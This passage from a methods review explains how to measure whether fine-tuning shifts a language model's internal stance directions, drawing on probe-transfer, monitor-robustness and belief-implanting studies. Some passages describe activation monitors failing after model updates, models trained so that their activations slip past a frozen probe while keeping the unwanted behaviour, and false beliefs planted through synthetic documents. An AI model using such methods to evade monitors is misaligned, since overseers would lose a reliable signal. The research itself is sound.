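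| Base model (AUC of its probe) | Successor | Transferred AUC | Retrained AUC | Angle | cos θ | Share of d′ kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (0.878) | Distilled | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 0.872 | 0.899 | 33.6° | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (0.908) | Distilled | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 0.925 | 0.948 | 24.2° | 0.91 | 0.90 |
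| Qwen2.5-14B (0.899) | Distilled | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 0.926 | 0.951 | 17.4° | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (0.931) | Distilled | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 0.938 | 0.948 | 17.1° | 0.96 | 0.99 |

The transferred probes' AUC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, and the size of the rotation didn't predict the change. This is good evidence that the old probes still worked, though it doesn't rule out some loss. For the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the 95% interval includes losses of up to 0.045, and Tsatsos warns that his intervals are too narrow because the test rounds share most of their training prompts.

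Under distillation, the probes kept more separation than predicted from the angle in all four families, by 6 to 16 percentage points. A rotation that mostly avoids the directions the probe relies on, as in the three-dimensional example, would produce this, and Tsatsos suggests this explanation too. The evidence is weak because the p-value of 0.035 is based on only four numbers. Under instruction tuning, the probes kept more separation than predicted in two families and less in the other two.

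The rotation of 30° to 35° wasn't specific to safety. Tsatsos built 38 control directions from the same prompts, using labels unrelated to safety. Thirty-five of the labels came from splitting the eight groups of prompts into two sets of four in every possible way. The other three were whether a prompt began with "How", whether it contained a capitalised word after the first, and whether it was longer than the median. Distillation rotated the safety direction slightly more than the directions for all 35 splits in three model families, and slightly less in the fourth. In every family, it rotated the direction for length more than the safety direction. A stance study can run the same check with its labels for tone and negation. If the directions for those labels rotate as much as the stance direction, the rotation isn't evidence that fine-tuning had an effect specific to politics.

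Testing a probe on a fine-tuned model is informative only if fine-tuning has changed the model's activations. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos also tried models trained from the same base models by reinforcement learning alone. Their activations had cosine similarities of at least 0.9998 with those of the base models, and the probes' AUC changed by at most 0.002. He left these models out because their activations had changed so little that a probe was unlikely to fail on them.

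The results held on a second set of prompts, made up of 1,319 harmless requests that sound dangerous and 655 toxic ones from the benchmark OR-Bench. The AUC changed by between −0.015 and +0.053, although the base models' scores started lower, at 0.67 to 0.84. But a cut-off that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

The probes' default cut-off, a score of zero, also did worse on the distilled models. It flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled models. Since the AUC hardly changed, the most likely reason is a shift that raised the scores of harmless and toxic prompts together. Researchers can also push activations past a cut-off on purpose. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) fine-tuned models to satisfy a frozen probe, and the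 activations crossed the probe's boundary although the models kept the unwanted behaviour.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to stance. The label in Tsatsos's study is harmfulness, or more exactly what a well-calibrated model should refuse. He didn't test whether the models used the direction, and he ran the chat models without their chat template. All the distilled models come from one recipe, and all the bases belong to the Qwen2.5 or Llama-3.1 families. A direction for views on rent control might also be more fragile than one for harm, which developers train their models to recognise.

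### Transferred probes that stopped working

The strongest evidence against relying on old probes comes from a study that tested smaller model changes over a larger grid of conditions. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for four properties: harmful prompts, high-stakes situations, personal information, and the difference between unsafe prompts and safe ones that resemble them. The probe for the last property is the refusal probe. Duan then applied the probes unchanged to updated versions of each model. The grid had 2,520 cells, one for each combination of model, property, update, layer and training subsample.

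| Update | Median change in AUC | Cells losing 0.05 or more | Cells ending below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, three types | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1% to 3% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA merged into the weights | −0.038 | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

Quantization, which stores a model's numbers with less precision to save memory, did almost no harm. The most harm came from QLoRA, which trains a LoRA adapter on a quantized model.

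How much a probe lost depended heavily on the property it monitored. Across all updates, 57% of the personal-information cells lost at least 0.05, compared with 8% of the refusal cells. These rates include the quantized models, where hardly anything changed. Without them, at least 82% of the personal-information cells and at least half of the harmfulness cells lost that much, compared with at most 12% of the refusal cells. The refusal probe rarely lost that much even though one of the adapters trained the models on refusal and safety, so retraining a behaviour doesn't necessarily break the probe for it.

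The harmfulness result is hard to reconcile with Tsatsos's main results, where probes for a similar property lost at most 0.011 on XSTest and 0.015 on OR-Bench after much heavier training. Duan recorded activations at a single token at the end of a chat-formatted prompt, while Tsatsos averaged them over the last eight tokens of raw text, which may be more stable. Duan's models are also generally smaller, and his prompts come from other sources. Duan used six fixed layers and Tsatsos chose the best ones, but this probably isn't the main reason, because when Tsatsos checked every layer with a mean-difference probe, the largest loss was 0.030. Neither experiment varied these factors one at a time.

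Duan's evidence is also narrower than the number of cells suggests. Merging an adapter into the weights made no real difference, so the fine-tuned cells come from about four distinct adapters on each of two models, or eight trained models, the same number as in Tsatsos's study. The two studies justify checking every fine-tune, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how often a stance probe would fail. The worked design records a single token, as Duan did, so we shouldn't assume it will have the stability Tsatsos found.

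### Repairing a probe can hide the shift

Most of the information that Duan's probes could no longer read was still in the updated models' activations. In 42 cells, he retrained the probe on the updated model and recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. He also tried a repair that needs no labels. He ran prompts through both versions of a model, fitted a map from the new activations to the old ones, and gave the mapped activations to the old probe. He counted a cell as repaired if it regained half of the lost AUC or rose above 0.70, and all 111 cells that needed repair met this criterion. The criterion is lenient, but the actual recovery was nearly complete. Probes for personal information returned to an AUC of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 on the original models. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs of activations made the probes worse.

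Leask and Al Moubayed reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They write a probe direction as a weighted sum of as few as ten of the model's own activations, with about the same performance. These probes are invariant to affine transformations of the activations (a linear map plus a constant). They found cases where base-model probes did badly on fine-tuned models partly because of such simple transformations, and where the underlying structure had changed less than other methods suggested.

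A pure rotation shows why a weighted sum can help. Suppose the direction is

w = a₁h₁ + … + a₁₀h₁₀,

where the h's are activations for ten texts. Instead of the numbers in w, one keeps the texts and the ten weights. To use the probe on a fine-tuned model, one runs the ten texts through it and adds up the new activations with the old weights. If fine-tuning has rotated every activation in the same way, the rebuilt direction has rotated with them, and every dot product is the same as before. The mean difference is itself a weighted sum of this sort, with a weight of +1/480 on each of 480 supporting passages and −1/480 on each of 480 opposing ones. Rebuilding it on the fine-tuned model gives the retrained mean-difference probe.

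*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect such transformations. It shows that if two models give identical outputs and both have a linear output step, their activations just before that step can differ only by an affine transformation. For example, if we double every activation at that point and halve the output weights, the model's outputs stay the same but every projection doubles. LoRA usually leaves the output weights unchanged, which rules out this example. Activations in earlier layers can change in more ways, because later layers can compensate.

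Mapping the new activations back to the old ones and rebuilding the probe's direction are both useful for monitoring, where the aim is to keep detecting the same thing, but they are unsuitable for measuring a shift. The map removes the movement that the researcher wants to measure. If it is a least-squares fit with a constant term, the mapped activations have the same average as the old ones on the texts used to fit it, so the common shift on those texts is exactly zero. A rebuilt direction isn't the fixed direction that the definition of a projection shift requires. Either method can show that a transferred probe failed because the activations moved in a simple way, but the shift itself has to be measured with the unmapped activations and the old direction.

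### Why a better retrained probe doesn't mean a stronger stance

If a retrained probe scores 0.97 on the fine-tuned model and the original probe scored 0.92 on the original model, the increase doesn't show that fine-tuning strengthened the stance. In Tsatsos's table, the retrained probe scored higher than the original in all eight cases, by 0.003 to 0.052. Half of those fine-tuned models had only learned to imitate a reasoning model, and a higher probe score is no evidence that this made them more opposed to harm.

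The AUC depends on the spread within each class as well as the distance between their means. If the means stay at −1 and +1 while the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.7, the AUC rises from 0.92 to 0.98. The retrained probe may also use a different feature. After fine-tuning on left-wing answers, a model might represent whether a passage resembles its training data, which would help separate left-wing from right-wing passages. If the passages are labelled by their author's stance, the model may only have become better at recognising authors.

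Researchers met the same problem with BERT and its relatives, earlier models built to analyse text rather than hold conversations. Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020), in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, trained linear probes on three such models before fine-tuning and again afterwards. One probe detected whether two neighbouring words in a sentence had been swapped. After the models were fine-tuned to judge whether sentences were grammatical, this probe's accuracy in the later layers rose by 3.4 to 5.4 percentage points, which looks like new knowledge of syntax.

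But those probes used only the special token at the start of each sentence. When Mosbach and colleagues averaged over all tokens instead, the gain shrank to between 0.7 and 1.7 points. They also found that fine-tuning one of the models, RoBERTa, made the first token spread its attention over more of the sentence. At least part of the gain therefore came from existing information reaching the token they probed. A stance probe on the last token of a passage could improve for the same reason, and an easy way to check is to compare it with a probe on the average of all the passage's tokens.

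A drop in probe accuracy is also hard to interpret. When Mosbach and colleagues fine-tuned models on the sentiment of film reviews, the word-order probe's accuracy fell by up to 7.2 points in the later layers. They couldn't tell whether the models had lost the information or only stopped storing it in a linearly separable form.

Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, fine-tuned five sizes of BERT on labelling tasks, such as marking parts of speech, and measured the distances between the clusters of examples with each label. Fine-tuning pushed the clusters apart, in different directions and by different amounts, but largely preserved their relative positions. This fits the later finding that old directions often survive in part. But the study isn't a close precedent, because the researchers trained these models on the same labels they then probed, whereas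 fine-tuning on slanted answers uses no stance labels.

They also found that fine-tuning made the clusters' arrangement in the training data less similar to their arrangement in the test data. For a small BERT classifying the function of prepositions, the correlation between the two arrangements fell from 0.82 to 0.44, and test accuracy fell from 86.3% to 85.1%. This is another reason to keep the fine-tuning data out of the test passages.

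### When the shift can be read

No standard cut-offs exist for these comparisons, so a researcher has to set them before looking at the fine-tuned model. In the table below, the transferred probe "holds" if an interval for the change in its AUC, calculated across topics, excludes any loss larger than a chosen limit such as 0.03. When AUCs are above about 0.97, d′ is a better measure than AUC. The angle between the two models' stance directions is "ordinary" if it is about the same as the angles for unrelated labels, such as tone and negation, and "large" if it is clearly greater. Even an ordinary angle can be wide enough to shrink the measured separation, so the angle always belongs in the report.

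| Transferred probe | Retrained probe | Angle | What the shift along the old direction permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds | About equal to the transferred probe | Ordinary | Read the common shift and the change in separation, after comparing both with the control fine-tunes |
| Holds | About equal to the transferred probe | Large | Read both in the same way. The rotation probably lies mostly in directions that the probe hardly uses |
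| Holds | Clearly better than the transferred probe | Any | Read the common shift. The change in separation covers only the old direction and may miss a difference that fine-tuning added elsewhere |
| Clearly worse | As good as the original probe, or better | Large | Don't read a smaller separation as the stances coming closer together, because a rotation could explain it |
| Clearly worse | As good as the original probe, or better | Ordinary | Hold off. Check the chat template, token position and normalisation, then whether the rotation or a wider spread along the old direction explains the loss |
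| Clearly worse | Worse by a similar amount | Ordinary | Read a smaller separation as the stances coming closer together, if the spread hasn't changed. The model may still hold the information in a non-linear form |
| Clearly worse | Worse by a similar amount | Large | Don't read the change in separation, because rotation and a real loss are mixed together |
| Near 0.5 | As good as the original probe, or better | Any | Don't read the shift as a change in stance, because the old direction no longer carries it |
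| Well below 0.5 | As good as the original probe, or better | Any | Look for swapped labels first. If there are none, the direction has reversed and the sign of the shift has lost its meaning |

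## Comparing the shift with what the model says

A projection shift that passes these checks still measures only a change in activations. To find out whether fine-tuning also changed the answers, a researcher has to ask the model the same questions before and after fine-tuning. The questions should come in more than one form, because a model may favour rent control in an essay and vote against it in a mock council.

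### Measuring the answers

Free-text answers are closest to ordinary use. The researcher asks both models an open question such as "What should the city do about rents?" and samples several answers from each. Two raters who don't know which model wrote each answer then label it as for, against, mixed or a refusal. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) uses automatic stance detection for this step and varies the wording of the prompts. A researcher who uses an automatic rater needs to check it against blind human labels on answers from both models.

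Forced choices are easier to score, but the format affects the result. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) cites a finding by Röttger and colleagues that models give substantively different answers when they must use the four-point scale of the Political Compass Test. *GYROval* (2026) reviews conflicting studies on whether forced choices weaken or strengthen the measured effects. An agree-disagree scale also biases answers toward agreement, which is why *Framing the Narrative* (2026) pairs a five-point scale with open answers. Choosing a middle option can mean either a neutral view or no view. *Think Again!* (2025) includes a "Refused" option in every question, which at least separates refusals from moderate answers.

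A model that is consistent in one format may not be consistent in another. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models took consistent positions in opinion surveys but voted inconsistently on bills and court cases. The text of a bill rarely makes clear which side is conservative. A stance study could therefore combine agree-disagree items in both wordings, choices between two policies in both orders, and votes on draft bills.

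The third measure is the log-odds of the answer,

log-odds = log P(Yes) − log P(No),

where P is the probability that the model gives to each word as its next token. This equals the logit difference from the steering tests, and it too can change a lot without changing the answer.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, give an extreme example. They showed Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, 1,200 conclusions, half of which followed from their premises. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%. Yet its log-odds of YES over NO ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUC of 0.887, and a probe reached 0.964. All the log-odds were on the YES side of the cut-off, on average 4.6 standard deviations from it. Moving the cut-off raised accuracy to 81%.

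Log-odds can mislead too. When Villuri and colleagues replaced the answer words with arbitrary letters, the AUC for a four-billion-parameter model fell to 0.03 in one option order, so it ranked nearly every pair the wrong way round. Laubrock (2026) takes sensible precautions in *Represented but misread*. He adds up the probabilities of the different spellings of each answer, averages over both option orders, and excludes from the statistical tests any condition where the two answers together get less than 30% of the probability.

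### Relating the two measurements

One can compare each prompt's projection shift with its change in log-odds. The correlation shows whether the prompts whose activations moved most also had the largest changes in their answers. It is best calculated within each topic and stance, because a topic that the training data covered heavily could otherwise drive both measures. The averages belong in the report too, because a common shift that changes every answer by the same amount produces no correlation.

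To compare shifts along different directions, the researcher should again use the original within-class standard deviation as the unit. *Neural Transparency* (2025) found that projections for different personality traits had very different scales, even after dividing by each direction's length.

Checkpoints saved during training show whether the answers or the projection changed first. If the answers change at step 200 and the projection only at step 600, the projection shift can't have caused the earlier change. But both measures usually grow during training, and any two growing curves correlate, so correlating the changes between successive checkpoints is a stricter test. Twenty checkpoints from one run still count as only one fine-tune.

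In a comparison of separately trained models, each model counts as one data point, however many prompts it answers. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen et al., 2026) notes that two unrelated measures will rank three models in the same or exactly opposite order one time in three. A correlation of 0.9 has an approximate 95% confidence interval of 0.09 to 0.99 with five models, and 0.76 to 0.96 with twenty.

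Searching for the best layer inflates correlations just as it inflates probe accuracy. With five models and no real relationship, a given layer has a 5% chance of showing a correlation beyond ±0.88. If 32 layers were independent, the chance of at least one such correlation would be 81%.

Even a reliable correlation can mislead if the models fall into two groups. Three left-slanted and three right-slanted fine-tunes may give a correlation near 1 because the groups differ on both measures, even if the measures are unrelated within each group. A better design varies the share of slanted examples across several levels, keeps the total number of examples fixed, and trains models with several random seeds at each level.

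### Shift with changed answers

When the projection and the answers both change, there are several possible explanations. The natural one is that the model uses the direction, and the shift changed the answers. Fine-tuning could also have produced the two changes separately, since it alters many weights at once. Or the model may have taken on a role that it drops under pressure.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested this last possibility by training Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents that supported a false claim, such as "cakes normally bake at 450°F", mixed with 40,000 ordinary web documents. A truth probe then classified most of the false claims as true and the facts they replaced as false, though less often for the most absurd claims. The models also used the claims in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven.

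A system prompt asserting the claim, without any training, also flipped the truth probe and led the model to use the claim in related tasks. But the prompted models often gave up the claim when another model argued against it or when they were instructed to scrutinise it, while the trained models mostly kept it. A stance study can add the same tests, using counterarguments and tasks where the stance matters but the prompt doesn't ask for it. It should also score ambiguous answers, which Slocum and colleagues skipped, because leaving them out would hide cases where a model had only become more evasive.

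To test whether the shift contributes to the new answers, a researcher can undo it while the fine-tuned model runs:

h′ = h − s̄u,

where s̄ is the average shift beyond that of the control fine-tunes. If a third of the change in log-odds disappears, about a third of it depends on the component along u at that layer. Equally large moves along directions fitted to shuffled labels provide a comparison.

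### Shift without changed answers

If the projection changes but the model's answers don't, the shift may be too small to reverse them, in which case the log-odds should still move. The model may not use the direction, or may use it only under conditions the test prompts don't reproduce. The shift could also be a side effect of training unrelated to the stance.

Vo and colleagues found this pattern in models that inherited a preference for owls. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each on 90 question-and-answer examples that named owls. These teacher models then continued number sequences, and the researchers kept only the outputs made of digits and punctuation. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on these numbers, trained the next copy on that copy's numbers, and continued to the tenth generation without using any text about owls.

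The researchers tested each model on 20 prompts that asked for a choice of animal, with three answers per prompt. For each lineage, they measured the projection along the average direction in which the other two lineages' teachers had moved away from the original model. These are the results for the tenth generation:

| System prompt | Answers mentioning an owl, by lineage | Prompts with a positive projection, in each lineage |
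|---|---|---|
| Default, as in training | 12, 11 and 15 of 60 | 20 of 20 |
| Empty | 0, 0 and 0 of 60 | 20 of 20 |
| Presents the model as ChatGPT | 1, 0 and 2 of 60 | 20 of 20 |

The original model mentioned owls in none of its 300 answers. With the empty system prompt, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls either, but their projections were positive on all twenty prompts at all 28 layers.

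A positive projection can be small, however. With the empty prompt, the projection averaged only 30% of its value with the default prompt. The teachers' projections were more than three times as large as their tenth-generation students' in the same condition, and the teachers still mentioned owls in 45 to 52 of 60 answers. The students' shift may have been too weak to produce the word. Comparing the probability of "owl" before and after training would test this.

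A positive projection is also weak evidence that the shift concerns owls. A fourth lineage, whose teacher produced only 444 usable examples, did not pass on the trait but still had positive projections with the default prompt. Its projection was close to zero with the empty prompt, however, which supports some link between the projection and the trait in the other three lineages.

In the steering test, Vo and colleagues took the direction from the original model to each tenth-generation student and added it to the original model's activations at layer 26. At the highest strength reported in the main comparison, 18.9% of answers mentioned an owl with the empty prompt and 21.1% with the default one. Directions from two control lineages produced no owl mentions. The added vector was 93% of the average activation length, and the researchers had measured its direction with the default prompt,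 where the students do mention owls. The test shows that the original model can name owls with an empty prompt when steered strongly, but not that the students' own smaller shift would be enough.

The raw projection rose from 0.23 at layer 1 to 156 at layer 27, mostly because the activations themselves grew, so the rise doesn't by itself show that the trait builds up towards the output. The projection divided by the average activation length was 0.19 at layer 8, 0.33 at layer 14, and 0.42 at both layer 16 and layer 24. Steering with the teachers' direction had a clear effect only from layer 21 onward.

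A keyword search counted the owls, and a human annotator agreed with it on all 340 answers in a blind check. Only 15 of those answers came from the tenth generation with the empty prompt, so the search could have missed a preference in up to about 20% of the answers there. Stances are harder to detect by keyword than owls, so a blind check should include many answers from any condition that appears to show no change.

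### Changed answers without a shift

Fine-tuning can change the answers without a shift in the projections. It could act on later layers or along another direction, alter how later tokens use the information, or affect only the answer format. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) reports something similar without fine-tuning. When models switched to a "thinking" mode, accuracy on one set of problems fell from 29.1% to 12.8%, while the AUC of probes for errors changed by at most 0.004. However, the AUC would stay the same if all the projections shifted by the same amount.

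Laubrock's study is the most thorough investigation of this pattern. It compares six base models with their post-trained versions. The models have 4 to 12 billion parameters and come from the Gemma 3, Qwen3, OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus 1.5 families. They judged whether a human or an AI had written each of 300 chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries, all in German. Laubrock scored the answers with a d′ calculated from the AUC of their log-odds. A negative d′ means that human texts tended to get higher log-odds for "AI" than AI texts did.

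Probes separated the texts well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for chats, 2.66 for newspapers and 3.70 for textbooks. Classifiers that only counted words did at least as well, so the probes may have detected little more than ordinary differences in style. The models' answers separated the texts poorly, with d′ often near or below zero. Post-training lowered the answers' d′ by 0.34 on average (95% interval 0.11 to 0.56, with the six model families as the sample), but it fell under all three prompt wordings in only eight of the 18 combinations of family and text type.

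In 23 of 36 conditions, the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts, so the decline was mostly in how the log-odds ordered the texts and involved few of the visible answers. A misplaced cut-off, like the one in Villuri and colleagues' small model, can't explain a d′ below zero, because moving a cut-off doesn't change the order of the texts.

To check whether the representation had changed, Laubrock trained probes on one version of each model and applied them to the other. For activations averaged over the text's tokens, the probes' d′ fell by at most 0.15 on average at any depth. At the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, it fell by 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the network.

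Most of the text probes for newspapers and textbooks were already at the highest d′ the test could register, which could hide some loss. The chats are more informative, and the largest loss there was 0.16. But Laubrock standardised each version's activations with its own means and standard deviations, which removes any common shift. The study therefore shows that the probe directions still separated the texts, but not whether post-training moved all the texts along them.

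For truth judgments, post-training had the opposite effect on the answers. Laubrock used 748 pairs of true and false negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes at the last token had a d′ at or near the maximum of 4.54 in every model, before and after post-training. The base models' answers scored only 0.80 for OLMo 2 and −0.88 for Apertus. Supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers, raised these scores to 3.36 and 4.54. The base models of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 already answered almost perfectly.

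### Where Laubrock located the change

Activation patching between versions of the same model helped locate the difference. In the Apertus base model, the answers on textbook summaries had a d′ of 0.43. Replacing the text's activations at layer 16 with those of the fine-tuned version left d′ at 0.43. Replacing the activations at the tokens after the text, which contain the question and the cue to answer, lowered it to −0.42. The fine-tuned model scored −0.04, so the patched model did worse than either version.

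In both models that Laubrock patched for authorship, the tokens after the text carried the difference from layer 14 of 32 onward. For negated statements, the same was true in four models from about the middle of the network onward. In earlier layers, the representation of the text sometimes mattered. In OLMo 2, the fine-tuned model's activations for the statement alone transferred 82% of the repair at layer 12. In the other three models, the largest share of the repair transferred this way was between 19% and 45%.

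These results don't show where the change began, because by the middle layers, the activations at tokens after the passage already contain information from it, carried over in earlier layers. Still, a probe on the passage alone could show no shift even if fine-tuning had changed how the model uses the passage, which is another reason for a stance study to measure at the start of the reply too.

### Two thousand labelled examples

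Laubrock also manipulated the training data directly. He fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without about 2,000 extra judgments of German news texts. The extra judgments had correct labels, labels based on a stereotype that AI writing is formal, random labels, or an unrelated question about the topic. Each condition had three training runs. The table gives the average d′ of the answers:

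| Extra examples | New news texts | Newspaper segments | Textbook summaries | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.30 | −0.06 | −0.12 | 0.04 |
| Correct labels | 4.28 | 2.18 | 1.39 | −0.58 |
| Stereotyped labels | 0.11 | −0.35 | 0.32 | −0.29 |
| Random labels | 0.13 | −0.06 | 0.03 | −0.21 |
| Unrelated question | 0.04 | −0.19 | −0.03 | 0.04 |

Correct labels greatly improved the answers on news and textbooks but made them worse than chance on chats. Probes on the text still transferred with almost no loss. The answers on chats probably reversed because features typical of AI news are more typical of human chats. A probe trained on news in the base model also put the chats in the wrong order, with a d′ of −0.44.

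Laubrock then compared this probe's scores with the fine-tuned models' answers to 300 chats. After training on correct labels, the correlation was 0.68. It was 0.70 among the human chats and 0.63 among the AI chats, so it didn't depend on the difference between the two classes. After training on random labels, it was 0.04. A classifier based on word counts had a correlation of 0.32 with the answers, and controlling for its scores left the probe's correlation at 0.63. A stance study could also fix the probe before training, compute correlations within each class, and include control fine-tunes and a text-only baseline.

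The experiment shows that a small amount of training data can determine how a model uses information it already represents. It doesn't explain the decline after the developers' own post-training, because fine-tuning on the ordinary conversations alone didn't reproduce that decline.

### A stance has no answer key

Questions about authorship and truth have correct answers, so Laubrock can score both the probe and the model's answers against the same labels. This also works for the stance of a text's author. For example, a researcher can ask the model whether a passage supports rent control and score its answer.

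The model's own stance has no ground-truth label. If a fine-tuned model starts to oppose rent control while its projection stays on the supporting side, we cannot show that it "really" supports rent control and misreports its view, or that training repaired or damaged its answers. We can measure how much the answers changed, whether they agree across formats, and whether they depend on the probe's direction.

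### Neither

When neither measure changes, the fine-tune may have had no effect on the stance, been too weak, or moved some topics one way and others the opposite way. The test conditions can also hide a change. Vo and colleagues would have missed the owls if they had looked only at answers with an empty system prompt.

A positive control helps to tell a real absence of signal from an insensitive test. Villuri and colleagues asked Qwen3-0.6B where a series of moves on a grid would end, and again it always answered YES to the proposed endpoint. A probe's AUC was only 0.581 for routes of four to six moves but 0.704 for routes of two or three, so the method could find a signal when the model had worked out part of the answer. In a stance study, a model fine-tuned to shift its stance blatantly can serve as the positive control.

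The researcher should also decide in advance how small a shift must be to count as no shift. In the neutral lineage, which started from an ordinary copy of the model, most projections differed reliably from zero, but none was larger than 1 in either direction, compared with 26 to 31 for the owl lineages with the empty prompt.

### A model results paragraph

Suppose a team fine-tunes Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 4,000 answers that favour more government action, and trains control models on balanced answers to the same questions. Each group has five training runs, and the test passages are the 320 locked ones from the worked design. With these invented numbers, the results paragraph could read:

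At layer 16, which we chose before fine-tuning, the slanted models' activations shifted towards "more government" by 0.60 standard deviations more than the controls' (95% interval 0.27 to 0.93). We found no clear difference in how far the two stances moved apart (0.05, −0.20 to 0.30). The original probe still separated the passages, with an AUC of 0.91 after fine-tuning and 0.92 before, and a retrained probe reached 0.92. The stance direction rotated about as much as the directions for tone and negation. On counterbalanced yes/no questions about the same four policies, the log-odds of supporting more government rose by 0.9 more in the slanted models than in the controls (0.4 to 1.4). Blind raters judged that 46% of the slanted models' free-text answers favoured more government, compared with 34% of the controls' (difference 12 points, 3 to 21). Votes on draft bills showed no clear difference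 (2 points, −6 to 10). Undoing the extra shift at layer 16 reduced the log-odds effect by 0.3 (0.1 to 0.5), while equally large moves along shuffled-label directions changed it by less than 0.05. In this model and on these policies, part of the effect of slanted training on the yes/no answers therefore depended on the activation shift.

The paragraph avoids several tempting claims:

- "The model now believes in bigger government." More than half of the free-text answers still didn't favour it, and the votes on bills hardly changed. The team also didn't test whether the new answers survive counterarguments.
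- "The stance lives in layer 16." The team measured there because the probe worked well there. Undoing the shift at that layer left about two thirds of the log-odds effect, and the shift itself may have begun in an earlier layer.
- "Fine-tuning polarised the model's view of politics." Both kinds of passage moved in the same direction by about the same amount.
- "Slanted data makes language models left-wing." The team tested one model on four policies about the size of government, which is only one part of what people mean by left and right.
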